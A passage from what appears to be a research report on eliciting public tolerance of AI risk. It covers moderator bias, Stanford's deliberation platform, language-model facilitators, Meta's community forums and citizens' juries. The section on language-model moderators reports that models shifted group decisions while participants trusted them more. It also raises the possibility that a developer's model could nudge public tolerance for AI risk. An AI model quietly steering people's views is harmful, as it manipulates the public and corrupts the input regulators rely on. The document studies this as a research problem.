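| Summarises | "Most of us seem comfortable" turns silence into agreement |

The graph of good and average drivers in the British workshops was both a prompt and a correction. The researchers could not estimate how much support, if any, it added, because no comparison group discussed the benchmark without it.

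*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) describes the first experiment to assign opinions to moderators at random. In 2007, 107 politics students at Yale met in 24 small groups to discuss their coursework and then voted on it by secret ballot. The result was binding, and the students did not know they were in an experiment. They first chose between three short papers and one short paper plus one long one.

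Twelve graduate students served as moderators. In some groups, the moderator read neutral statements. In others, the moderator read three short arguments for one of the options, at the beginning, middle and end of a 15-minute discussion, and nodded or shook their head as students spoke. The table shows how many students favoured the long paper, with the votes worked out from the published percentages:

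| Moderator's script | Students | Favoured the long paper beforehand | Voted for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41 | 8 | 7 (17%) |
| For three short papers | 34 | 4 | 1 (3%) |
| For the long paper | 32 | 4 | 12 (38%) |

A moderator who argued for the unpopular long paper raised its share of the vote by about 20 percentage points. The students then discussed their exams, with newly assigned scripts. The more popular option won 94% of the vote with a neutral moderator but only 74% when the moderator argued against it.

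These effects are large for a few scripted sentences, and the moderators complained that the script left them feeling paralysed. But the results are less certain than they look, because Spada and Vreeland treated the students as independent of one another. They did so because they had formed the groups at random, but members of a group were no longer independent after 15 minutes of argument. The effect of arguing for the long paper was 2.5 times its standard error, and researchers usually look for a ratio of at least about two. If a fifth of the variation in votes came from differences between groups, the ratio would fall to about 1.9. The similar result for exams makes it unlikely that chance explains both, but the true effect could be much smaller or larger than 20 points.

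The scripts also mixed endorsement with argument. Moderators who favoured the long paper told students that they could use the short one as a draft for it, which is a good reason to change one's vote. The experiment can't separate students who found this convincing from students who followed the moderator's lead. This distinction matters for risk tolerance because someone who accepts driverless taxis after learning that a regulator can suspend them is responding to relevant information, not just to the moderator's approval.

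An effect of this size would matter a great deal to a regulator. Suppose acceptance falls by 20 percentage points for each tenfold rise in risk, as in the earlier example based on Liu's ladder of death rates. A moderator who raised acceptance by 20 points would then make the death rate that half the group accepts ten times higher.

Spada and Vreeland also review evidence from outside the classroom. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu studied a national consultation on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, where organisers had selected moderators at random from officials and civic leaders. Differences between moderators accounted for more than a third of the variation in outcomes, and participants' opinions shifted towards those of their moderators. The researchers recorded the moderators' preferences a week after the discussions, so the groups may also have influenced their moderators,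 though hardly enough to explain the whole pattern. Farrar and colleagues ran an experiment comparing active and passive moderators who kept their opinions to themselves, and found no robust difference in participants' policy views. Opinionated moderators therefore seem to pose a greater risk than active ones.

### The other people in the room

Participants influence one another too, and a simple model separates the possible causes of someone's answer:

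*y* = *μ* + *m* + *c* + *g* + *e*

Here *y* is the person's answer after the discussion, *μ* is the overall average, and *m* is the moderator's effect. The term *c* is the effect of the group's composition, such as whether it mixes drivers with non-drivers. The term *g* is the effect of anything peculiar to that one discussion, such as a forceful first speaker, and *e* is what remains of the individual's own view. Researchers can distinguish *m* from *g* only if each moderator leads several groups. To distinguish *m* from *c*, they also have to assign moderators at random across the different kinds of group.

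The British driving workshops included only one group for each combination of place and driving status, so they could not separate the effects of those characteristics from the effects of a single group's discussion. The Leicester non-drivers' unanimous doubts about other people's driving may reflect the experience of walking and cycling in a busy city, or they may have come from one vivid story early in the session.

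Rules about who speaks can matter nearly as much as the moderator's opinions. Spada and Vreeland also randomly assigned some groups to a strict rule that everyone must get a chance to speak before anyone could speak twice, with a time limit on each turn. In the first discussion, this raised the vote for the less popular option by 17 points, regardless of which script the moderator followed. In the second discussion, where even fewer students began in the minority, the rule had no significant effect. The first result suggests that free discussion can suppress a minority view even when the moderator is neutral.

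A group's composition also affects who talks. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (cited in Spada and Vreeland) found that women had substantially less influence on discussion than men, except in groups with many women or groups with few women that had to decide unanimously. A moderator who hears little from women in a group on medical AI might therefore wrongly conclude that they have few objections. Online formats may help, but Kennedy, Sokhey and colleagues (2021) reported mixed results from hundreds of online sessions with more than 1,600 people.

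In *Deliberation in group decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe found that discussion moderated people's preferences in an experiment with like-minded and mixed groups. Some critics of group discussion fear the opposite, that like-minded people will push one another to extremes. According to *Deliberation and Polarization*, which reports the same experiment, the 216 participants were dividing real money between themselves and a refugee organisation. Like-minded groups might behave differently when they discuss a tolerable rate of AI error, because they would have no obvious point to converge on, as fairness provides when people divide money.

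Only one of the experiments above came close to varying both the moderation and the mix of opinions. It randomised the moderator's script and checked for group pressure. *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (2019) describes a more direct study of both factors in Singapore, in which 510 citizens discussed policy on an online platform. Both factors affected how participants felt about the experience, which is a different outcome from the views they came away with. The paper also cites earlier evidence that moderation can make people suspicious or lead them to censor themselves.

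### Software in the moderator's chair

One remedy for moderator bias is to replace human moderators with fixed rules. Stanford's online deliberation platform, described in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026), does this for video discussions, ideally with 8 to 15 people. Participants join a visible queue and normally speak for up to 45 seconds. Anyone who has been silent for about three minutes gets a private invitation to speak. The group votes on when to move to the next topic, and software flags abusive language for human supervisors. The platform never gives an opinion, summarises the discussion or corrects a false statement, which removes several of the ways a moderator can influence a discussion listed in the table above.

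*Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, by Herne and Grönlund, compared the automated platform with human moderators in Finland. The study randomly assigned 671 people to discuss drug policy and fuel taxes in person with a human moderator, on Zoom with a human moderator, or on the platform. Opinions moved in the same direction in all three conditions, by only slightly different amounts. Gelauff and colleagues report that an audio-only randomised trial in Nepal mostly confirmed this.

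These trials are good evidence that the software can do a trained moderator's job, but they don't show that either is neutral. All the Finnish groups read the same briefing materials, so any slant would have moved all of them in the same direction. Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues' *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, an outline of the same trial, predicted that opinions would become more progressive on average. The researchers may have known what better-informed people tend to think, but one would also expect this prediction if the materials leaned progressive.

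A larger American project has the same limitation. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes 962 people who discussed climate policy on the Stanford platform and a control group of 661 who only answered the questionnaires. Participants changed their views significantly on 66 of 72 proposals, almost always towards doing more about climate change. The control group makes it unlikely that outside events caused the shift. But without groups that had human moderators or different briefings, the project can't show how much of the shift came from the software, the briefing materials, the experts or the other participants.

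On the Stanford platform, whoever writes the agenda takes on much of a moderator's discretion. Organisers choose the arguments that appear on screen, and some of the private invitations mention an argument the group has neglected. This is fair if the list of arguments is fair. For a discussion of AI risk, someone still has to decide whether the list should include human extinction, because queueing the speakers doesn't settle that.

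### Moderators built on language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can do much more than manage a queue. The best-known early example is the "Habermas Machine" of Tessler and colleagues (2024), which repeatedly drafts statements on political issues that a group might agree on. It performs only one of a moderator's tasks, summarizing, but more recent experiments have put language models into the conversation.

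In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave 281 groups of five a puzzle in which each member knew different facts about three fictional cities. Each group had to choose the best city to host a sports event, and could identify it only by pooling those facts. Some groups had no moderator, some saw a single reminder to share information, and others had a human or a language model as moderator. The model, which posted at least every 90 seconds, got the quietest members to contribute more, so groups shared more information. But neither kind of moderator significantly improved the final choice. The human moderators were ordinary participants rather than professionals, so the experiment can't show how the model compares with an expert.

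In a similar experiment with 414 people, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports that a model addressing the whole group did best at bringing out information about the strongest candidate. In half of those groups, two or three members learned all of that candidate's exceptional qualities. Bringing out information may be more relevant to a focus group than reaching the right decision, because the purpose of a focus group is to find out what people know and think.

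In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked groups of three to divide real donations among charities after five-minute text discussions. Across two studies with 879 people, facilitation by language models did not significantly improve agreement, but participants preferred having it. They said the models made the discussion more inclusive, although neither surveys nor transcripts showed more equal participation.

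The models also moved some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the average share of 33 points. Under the earlier assumption about Liu's ladder, the same shift in people's acceptance of a risk would nearly double the tolerated death rate. However, Parisi and colleagues found the effect in an exploratory analysis, and 5.5 points is the largest of many possible shifts, so some of it may be chance. More worryingly, participants reported greater trust in the process under the same conditions in which the models influenced the outcome.

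### AI moderators on the subject of AI

Using an AI moderator creates a conflict of interest when the subject is AI risk. Its developer may gain if the public tolerates more risk, and could influence the discussion through training or instructions without anyone in the group noticing. Even a neutral model would demonstrate the technology under discussion, so participants who find it helpful and polite may become more relaxed about AI in general, including systems that have little in common with it.

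An AI moderator could also affect who attends. Experimental evidence suggests that people are less willing to join a discussion led by AI, particularly if they consider AI risky. Suppose that half of the public is worried about AI and that worried people are half as likely to attend as others. They would then make up a third of the participants. If 20% of worried people and 60% of the others would accept a particular system, acceptance would be 40% among the public but 47% among participants before the discussion began.

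A direct test would assign groups at random to human moderators or to models from several developers, and have some groups discuss AI risk and others an unrelated risk, such as food safety. If the models raised tolerance for AI risk more than for the other risk, the difference would measure the conflict. Until someone runs such a test, a regulator would be wise to use human moderators or a simple rule-based platform for discussions of AI risk, and to reserve language models for tasks that people can check, such as transcription.

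### Safeguards

Spada and Vreeland suggest several precautions that their experiment did not test. Organisers could ask moderators about their own views beforehand and warn participants that a moderator may influence them. Research on persuasion shows that such warnings can increase resistance, but too strong a warning might lead people to dismiss accurate corrections as well.

A script makes moderators behave more alike, which helps researchers compare groups, but it does not make the moderators neutral. The Yale moderators followed their scripts closely, and the scripts themselves shifted the votes. For AI risk, it would make sense to have both an enthusiast and a critic approve the topic guide, including the follow-up questions, before the first session.

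If researchers use several moderators and assign them to groups at random, the moderators' leanings can cancel out. If each moderator typically shifts a group's answers by 10 points in one direction or the other, the average across four moderators would typically be off by 5 points, and across 25 by 2. But this works only if their leanings are independent, and 25 moderators from a consultancy that promotes driverless cars could all lean the same way. A language model that leads a thousand groups is still a single moderator, and any bias it has will remain in the average. Researchers can also pair moderators with opposing views. Spada and Vreeland cite evidence that competing messages can offset each other.

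Publishing the transcripts, with names removed, would let outsiders count which answers the moderator challenged and which arguments never received a reply. Transcripts omit nods and tone of voice, so video is better where participants agree to it. If software moderates, organisers should also publish its instructions and a log of every prompt. The Stanford platform randomly withholds some invitations to speak, which lets its designers estimate their effect. Human moderators could randomly withhold optional prompts in the same way. Participants' ratings are a poor substitute for these checks. Nesta's participants rated the quality of their discussions 4.76 out of 5, and Parisi's participants felt more included by models that had not made participation more equal.

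## Deliberative polls on AI

James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, introduced the deliberative poll in the 1990s to find out what people would think about an issue if they had the time and information to consider it properly. Focus groups also involve discussion, but they can't show what the wider public would say after the same discussion, or how far it changed anyone's mind. The lab has run more than 150 deliberative polls, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026).

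Organisers start with a random sample, because people who volunteer for a public meeting tend to care more than most about its subject. They survey everyone before sending out any material, so that the first answers record ordinary opinion. Participants then receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, so that they don't rely on the most confident person in the room for facts. An outside committee checks that the briefing is balanced.

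Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, which the organisers also form at random so that people hear from others unlike themselves. Each group then writes questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answer them instead of giving a lecture. Participants don't have to reach agreement, and the lab tells its moderators not to take a show of hands because it could put pressure on the minority. Finally, everyone answers the first questionnaire again, as does a control group that had no briefing or discussion.

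In-person polls usually bring 200 to 300 people together for several days, but the online versions are much shorter. One of the AI polls described below had two and a half hours of scheduled small-group time per person. Based on the totals Gelauff and colleagues list, the poll's 535 participants shared 88 hours of group time, or about ten minutes of talk each.

### Separating deliberation from drift

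Opinions can change between two surveys for reasons unrelated to the event. A scandal may make the news, or people may think harder about a question because someone has already asked it once. A difference-in-differences calculation removes such influences by subtracting the control group's change from the participants' change:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

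Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, give figures for a 2022 poll on bullying and harassment in virtual worlds. The table shows the share of answers that were "no opinion":

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7.3% | 3.3% | −4.0 points |
| Control group | 9.4% | 7.6% | −1.8 points |
| **Effect of the event** | | | **−2.2 points** |

Without the control group, the organisers would have credited deliberation with nearly twice its real effect.

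The calculation assumes that participants would have changed as much as the controls if they had not deliberated. Random assignment makes this plausible, but only if both groups keep their members. For a 2023 poll on chatbots, the polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in four countries, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 39% of those invited to deliberate took part, while 74% of those assigned to the control group completed the second survey. Many of the controls would therefore not have attended the deliberation if invited.

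Of the people they invited, the organisers sent the second survey only to those who attended. If they had also surveyed the absentees, they could have compared everyone they invited with the uninvited controls, as medical trials do. For example, if the invited group had moved 0.2 points more than the controls, and invitations affected only the 39% who attended, the effect on attendees would be 0.2/0.39, or about half a point.

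Another solution is to have the comparison group discuss a different topic. Gelauff and colleagues describe a Norwegian study by Arnesen and colleagues that did this when studying support for AI in the public sector. Everyone compared had chosen to attend an event, so that choice could not explain the difference between the groups.

The control groups also show that people don't hold many of these opinions firmly. When two people in the 2022 control group rated a proposal differently, the one who rated it higher did so again in the second survey only about 65% of the time on a typical question, compared with 50% by chance. Among participants, the figure was 62%. (The 65% and 62% are converted from a rank correlation in Goyal and colleagues' paper.) Most of the reshuffling happened without any deliberation, so these polls are much better at measuring average opinion than at showing why any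 one person changed their mind.

### Agents and AI glasses

Much of the evidence on AI comes from the Community Forums that Meta has held with the Stanford lab since 2022. The first was the poll on virtual worlds, with more than 6,000 participants in 32 countries. In 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals about chatbots, such as whether chatbots should reveal that they are bots and whether people should be allowed to use them for romantic relationships. The 2024 forum, on AI agents that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, had roughly 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants were less comfortable with agents completing tasks on their own if users couldn't see what the agents were doing.

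In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, the 503 participants in the United States and India favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to these riskier uses if there were safeguards for privacy or user control, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Neither account gives percentages, so they don't show how many participants changed their minds. The lab planned a second forum with more companies for 2026, but its results do not seem to have been published yet.

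The condition about final approval is hard to translate into a tolerated failure rate because the rate depends on how carefully users check. If an agent gets one payment in 100 wrong, a user who catches 80% of the mistakes before approving payments ends up with one wrong payment in 500. If the same user starts approving out of habit and catches only 20%, the rate rises to one in 125. Participants who asked for final approval presumably imagined themselves checking carefully.

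Meta and the lab held a separate forum that month on AI glasses, which can record what the wearer sees. The proposals covered arrangements that also apply to agents: the system acts alone, asks first, or waits for an instruction. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) gives these results for the 319 American participants:

| When the glasses record | Support | Oppose | Average rating (0–10) |
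|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever the AI decides to | 18.2% → 16.0% | 54.7% → 72.7% | 3.1 → 2.4 |
| When the AI suggests it and the wearer agrees | 41.3% → 46.0% | 29.4% → 32.9% | 5.6 → 5.6 |
| Only when the wearer directs it | 72.5% → 85.5% | 8.5% → 3.4% | 7.9 → 8.6 |

These are changes among participants only, before subtracting any change in the control group. Opposition to glasses that act alone rose by 18 points, but support fell by only about two. The combined share of people with no opinion or in the middle of the scale fell by the other 16 points. Deliberation seems to have helped undecided people reach a view more than it converted supporters.

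Fewer than half of participants supported glasses that ask permission first, which seems inconsistent with the interest in final approval at the Industry-Wide Forum. The proposal said the glasses would "interrupt my experience" to ask, and people may welcome an interruption before a bank transfer but resent one before every photograph. An approval step is therefore unlikely to raise tolerance equally for all tasks.

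Participants in the glasses forum rated the same proposals for the present and for a future ten years away in which many people wear AI glasses. Imagining that future made almost no difference. After the forum, 16.2% supported glasses that act alone in that future, compared with 16.0% for the present. Participants in the British driving workshops, by contrast, expected to demand less proof of safety once automated vehicles were common. People may still become more tolerant once AI glasses are common.

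The share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 38% to 47%. It rose by 1 to 12 points in each of the ten national samples that the lab compares from 2023 to 2025. Over one weekend, the Americans became both more positive about AI and stricter about who controls it, so general enthusiasm is a poor guide to risk tolerance.

### A poll on the Colorado AI Act

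In October 2025 the lab asked the public about the main ideas in Colorado's 2024 AI Act. The act covered systems that help make important decisions about people, and it required companies using them to assess their impact and notify consumers beforehand. It also gave people who received an unfavourable decision further rights, including the right to an explanation, to the correction of wrong data, and to an appeal to a human where technically feasible (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). Colorado has since narrowed the act (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026).

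The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed consumer rights, the duties of AI developers and of companies using AI, and the use of AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The page does not report whether opinions changed. Gelauff and colleagues' catalogue instead dates the poll to September and lists 186 participants, a discrepancy the lab should clear up.

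The sample sizes limit what the poll could detect. The p-values for the glasses forum imply that individual changes in ratings had a standard deviation of about 3.6 points on the 0–10 scale. If answers about the Colorado law were equally changeable, the 95% margin of error on the national effect would be

1.96 × 3.6 × √(1/202 + 1/273) ≈ 0.65 points

For Colorado, the same formula gives a margin of 1.3 points. The largest change in the glasses table was about 0.8 points, so the Colorado sample could easily miss a change that large. The Colorado results would have been the least precise, even though the state's legislators had the most use for them. Influence among members of the same group probably makes the true margins wider still.

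### Information, discussion or politeness

The control groups in Meta's forums, like those in the American climate project, isolate the effect of the whole event but not of its parts. Organisers could separate these effects by randomly assigning some people to read the briefing without discussing it, and others to read it and hear the experts.

In a 2021 poll on political, climate and economic reforms, with 617 people from 38 American colleges and universities, Goyal and colleagues found some evidence that discussion influenced opinions. A language model rated 6,232 statements from 0 (opposition) to 2 (support). In groups where the average statement about a proposal was one point more supportive, support for the proposal rose by 1.6 points more on a 0–10 scale. Among group members who had said nothing about the proposal, it rose by 1.2 points more.

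The researchers warn that these links may not be causal, since people might have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then expressed their new views in the discussion. The result for silent members makes this less likely. The platform assigned people to groups at random, so silent members' private reactions to the briefing should have had little to do with talkative members' reactions. Some doubt remains because people who disagree with the way a discussion is going may be the ones who fall silent.

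Supportive talk was also associated with larger changes when the statements scored higher for justification. Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that good reasons persuade. However, the score measured whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes", so a well-told story about one cancelled operation would score highly, while an accurate error rate might not. If stories persuaded people, the member with the worst experience could sway a group setting a limit on failures.

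The effect of politeness is harder to measure. Participants in every country rated the 2023 forum at least eight out of ten, and people who enjoyed the event may give answers they think will please their hosts. The control group can't reveal this effect because its members didn't attend. But the answers did not simply become more favourable to Meta's products. Across the four countries, the statement about AI that gained the most agreement was that chatbots replicate biases in their training data, and participants in the glasses forum became even more opposed to glasses that act on their own. They might still have endorsed sensible-sounding safeguards to please the academics. A different organisation could test this by repeating the survey some months later without mentioning the event.

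A later survey would also show whether the changes last. Participants in Meta's forums answered the second questionnaire after the final session with the experts, when the arguments were fresh. Public opinion can also shift a lot between polls. Before the 2023 forum, 50% of American participants thought that AI had a positive impact on their lives, but only 38% did before the 2025 forum. That fall is larger than the rise during either event, though the samples differed and the 2023 question was about generative AI.

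The results could still be useful even if the changes in opinion fade. Fishkin's aim is to find out what people think when they are well informed, and a juror who later forgets the evidence may still have reached the right verdict. But the public has to live with a safety threshold for years. If participants return to their old opinions within months, a regulator can defend the threshold as the result of careful thought, but can't expect most people to agree with it.

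### The people who stay at home

YouGov interviewed 16,344 people for the 2023 forum, and only 9% of them took part. The interviewees came from panels of people who had signed up to answer surveys, so even the full group was not a random sample of the public. YouGov weighted the results to match each country's population by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and Chang and colleagues conclude that the results apply to the general population. But if too few people who dislike AI took part, weighting would correct for that only to the extent that characteristics such as age or education predict the dislike.

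Chang and colleagues compare participants' opinions with those of the control group to check that the two groups were alike. But everyone in the control group had also expressed interest in the event. A better test would compare participants with the 10,868 people who were not interested, whom the organisers had also interviewed.

People are reluctant to join discussions run by AI, but *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports that those who see benefits in AI are less reluctant, which could add to this problem. The lab describes its own discussion platform as "AI-assisted", so an invitation that mentions this could skew the sample towards people who are enthusiastic about AI.

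### When AI companies help run the poll

Meta had a commercial interest in every forum it held. It chose the four countries for the 2023 event, and all four have many Meta users. In *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab promised public input on "tech policy and product development decisions". The lab's account of the results names the companies as partners but does not make clear who paid.

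The organisers' main safeguard is outside vetting. For the Industry-Wide Forum, academics and groups including the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the briefing for balance and accuracy, and some of them also served on the expert panels. The lab promised to publish the findings. These measures offer real protection against a slanted briefing, but they would be stronger if all the reviewers were independent of the project. One reviewer, the Collective Intelligence Project, announced in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that it had joined the forum as a partner.

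Vetting also does less to ensure a fair choice of questions. Reviewers can make sure that the arguments for and against a proposal are fair, but participants can vote only on the proposals they are given. The three proposals about recording all concerned how much control the wearer should have. Participants raised concerns about strangers who might not want to be filmed, but none of the proposals would have given those strangers a say.

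The results on rules for public places show how much the findings can depend on which proposals participants are asked to rate. After deliberation, 68% of American participants agreed that people should decide for themselves how to use AI glasses in public, and 64.5% opposed having no rules. Opponents and supporters of regulation could each quote one of these figures. A proposal for a specific rule, such as requiring a recording light that the wearer can't switch off, would have been more informative.

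Companies and others can also use the results in ways that participants did not intend. MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* concluded from the 2023 forum that the industry could benefit from advertising campaigns that teach consumers about the technology. *DeliberationBench* uses the American results of the same forum, along with three other polls, as a standard for judging how language models influence their users' opinions. A sponsor's influence on the questions could therefore carry over into tests of AI models.

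In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. A less drastic remedy for polls would be to let companies pay into a common fund while an outside body chooses the questions. Organisers could also test for bias by giving half the groups an agenda written by the companies and the other half one written by the companies' critics, then asking both halves some of the same questions. If their answers to those questions differed, the agenda would be the likely reason.

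### Asking for a failure rate

None of these polls appears to have asked for a numerical failure rate. The published questions mostly ask people to rate proposals from 0 to 10. An average of 8.6 for control by the wearer shows strong support, but not how many accidental recordings people would tolerate.

A poll could ask for a rate without changing Fishkin's design. For an agent that pays household bills, the question might be as follows, with figures invented for illustration:

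> People who pay their own bills make about 20 wrong payments in every 10,000. An AI agent that pays bills without asking would save each household about two hours a month, and the company refunds any loss within a week. (a) How low would the number of wrong payments in every 10,000 have to be for the agent to need no further improvement? (b) Above what number should a regulator suspend the agent, even if the company is still improving it?

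Part (a) elicits the acceptable level of risk and part (b) the limit of tolerable risk, in HSE's sense. Respondents would also need the options "I would not accept this agent at any rate" and "don't know". A random half of respondents would read about an agent that asks for approval before each payment, and comparing the two halves' answers would show how much people value that safeguard. The briefing would have to explain the drawbacks of a stricter limit, and the experts could debate whether the company's error figures are credible.

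Because the answers might range from one in 10,000 to several hundred, it would make sense to compare ratios rather than differences. Suppose the participants' typical answer to part (b) rose from 4 to 12 while the control group's rose from 4 to 6. The event would have doubled the tolerated rate, since (12/4)/(6/4) = 2. Zeros and refusals would need a separate count because they have no usable ratio.

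People might also stick to the number they gave in the first survey, however much they had learned since. To check, organisers could omit the question from the first survey for a random half of the participants and compare the two groups' final answers.

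## Citizens' assemblies and juries on AI

Members of a citizens' assembly recommend a rule by debating a draft and voting on it. They can also attach conditions or propose safeguards that no questionnaire writer thought of. If a deliberative poll asked several hundred people for a tolerable failure rate, it would produce several hundred answers, and a regulator would still have to turn them into a rule. But an assembly's recommendation alone doesn't show how many members had doubts about it.

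### Forty people from 7,000 letters

Organisers normally choose the members by a two-stage lottery. They write to a large random sample of the population, then draw the panel at random from the people who volunteer, using quotas or weights so that it resembles the population in characteristics such as age and education. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes this process for an assembly that the centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the people who received a letter, 734 completed a survey about AI, 177 of those volunteered for four days of discussion, and 40 took part.

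The second draw corrects some of the bias in who volunteers. University graduates made up 49% of the volunteers but 37.5% of the panel, so a graduate who volunteered had about a 17% chance of a seat, compared with about 28% for other volunteers. The draw could not correct for characteristics the organisers left out. They had asked all the volunteers how they felt about AI, but they selected by canton, sex, age, education and political leaning and did not use those answers. The panel may therefore have been keener on AI, or more afraid of it, than the region as a whole.

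Members spent much of the first weekend learning. Marcel Salathé, the centre's co-director, explained how AI works, and two members of parliament discussed regulation and data security. After more expert talks on the second day, members worked in small groups to identify the issues that mattered most to them. On the second weekend, they narrowed eight clusters of issues to five, and five working groups each set objectives for one cluster. On the last day, members drafted proposals, debated them as a full group, settled disagreements by vote and edited the wording together.

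### What the Swiss assembly proposed

The assembly produced 20 proposals, although the English translation lists only 19. The oversight proposals include a new federal office for AI, an independent body to audit whether people and companies use AI responsibly, and a federal task force on cybercrime. Members also wanted to tax providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. None of the proposals specifies a failure rate or a level of risk that would be too high.

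The organisers published no vote counts, so it is unclear whether any given proposal passed unanimously or by a single vote. In an exit survey, 39 members rated their satisfaction with the final report at 10.4 out of 11 on average, and none rated it negatively. Few members can have strongly objected to the report as a whole, but some may still have disliked individual proposals.

The survey of 734 residents covered many of the same topics. The priorities in the table come from a question that let respondents choose up to two. The EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* gives the 40% figure, and the 17% is converted from a share of all answers.

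| Subject | Survey of 734 residents | Assembly of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% want strict public control of AI development, 12% disagree | Legislation and an independent audit body |
| Who should govern AI | Swiss government 31%, don't know 27%, independent bodies 17% | A new federal office |
| Hacking and cyberattacks | 81% very or extremely concerned | A federal task force |
| Jobs | 59% very or extremely concerned, about 17% make it a priority | One of the five issues, including the tax on providers |
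| Telling humans from machines | 90% want AI to identify itself | A label for work made by humans |
| AI that is too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% very or extremely concerned, 40% make preventing it a priority | No specific proposal |

On most subjects, the assembly responded to a concern by proposing an institution. More than a quarter of survey respondents didn't know who should govern AI, while the assembly settled on a federal office. Assembly members also gave jobs much more prominence than survey respondents did.

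The gap is widest on uncontrollable AI. In the message introducing their proposals, members called for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself, but no proposal puts this into practice. They may have concluded that the danger was remote, or found it too hard to write a proposal about. The expert talks may also have told them little about it, since the organisers' summary of the programme mentions no session on losing control of AI. Asking members the survey's questions again at the end would have shown whether their concern had faded. A weakness of the survey is that only about a tenth of the people contacted replied, and the organisers suspect that the subject put off people who knew little about AI.

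### Accuracy against explanation

Two British citizens' juries came closer to measuring risk tolerance because they had to choose between stated levels of accuracy. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes how the juries, with 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry, considered whether AI should explain its decisions even if this makes them less accurate. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, helped commission the juries for guidance it was writing.

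The organisers recruited jurors through advertisements, mostly on a job website, rather than by lottery. They picked 36 of the 451 applicants to match the English population, including its views on automation. Jurors received £500 for five days in February 2019. They heard one expert argue for accuracy and another for explanations, and also heard from neutral experts on the technology and the law.

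Jurors then considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. For each use, they voted anonymously for one of three systems. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Project explAIn* (2019) gives the accuracy levels. The last row of the table shows the average error rate of the systems that jurors chose.

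| System | Stroke | Kidney | Job | Rehabilitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% accurate, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| 85% accurate, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| 95% accurate, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |
| **Average error rate chosen** | **6%** | **6%** | **14%** | **17%** |

For the medical decisions, nearly all jurors gave up the explanation to avoid errors. For hiring and criminal justice, at least three-quarters accepted 10 or 20 more wrong decisions in every 100 in exchange for some explanation. One juror compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up. But rejected job applicants could use an explanation to do better next time, and jurors doubted that there was a single best person for a job. They also worried more about biased data in hiring and criminal justice than in medicine.

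Thirteen of the 36 jurors said it was very or fairly important for a patient to receive an explanation of a kidney match, yet only three voted for a system that offered one. At least ten jurors therefore wanted an explanation but gave it up for accuracy, a trade-off that a simple question about explanations would not have revealed.

As in a conjoint survey, the options offered affect the answers. The organisers chose accuracy levels that were easy to tell apart rather than realistic. If the three systems had been 93%, 94% and 95% accurate, more jurors might have wanted an explanation even in the stroke scenario. Some experts also think the choice is artificial, because developers can sometimes make a system both accurate and explainable. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute accept this criticism, but wanted a clear choice that would show how much people valued explanations.

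Jurors also had no option to reject all three systems or to add a different safeguard. In separate juries described in RSA's *Public services need citizen engagement on AI*, participants wanted human oversight of AI in criminal justice and an outside body to audit its use in recruitment. They also worried about a lack of empathy in healthcare. The choice between accuracy and explanation may therefore have left out the safeguards that some people care about most.

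The juries' findings informed guidance from the ICO and the Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The guidance advises organisations to consider the context when they explain AI decisions. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* reports a later survey by other researchers, in which people used a slider to trade accuracy against explainability for five applications of AI. They generally put accuracy first. Regulators should therefore be careful about assuming that the wider public shares the juries' preference for explanations in non-medical uses.

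### A lighter version online

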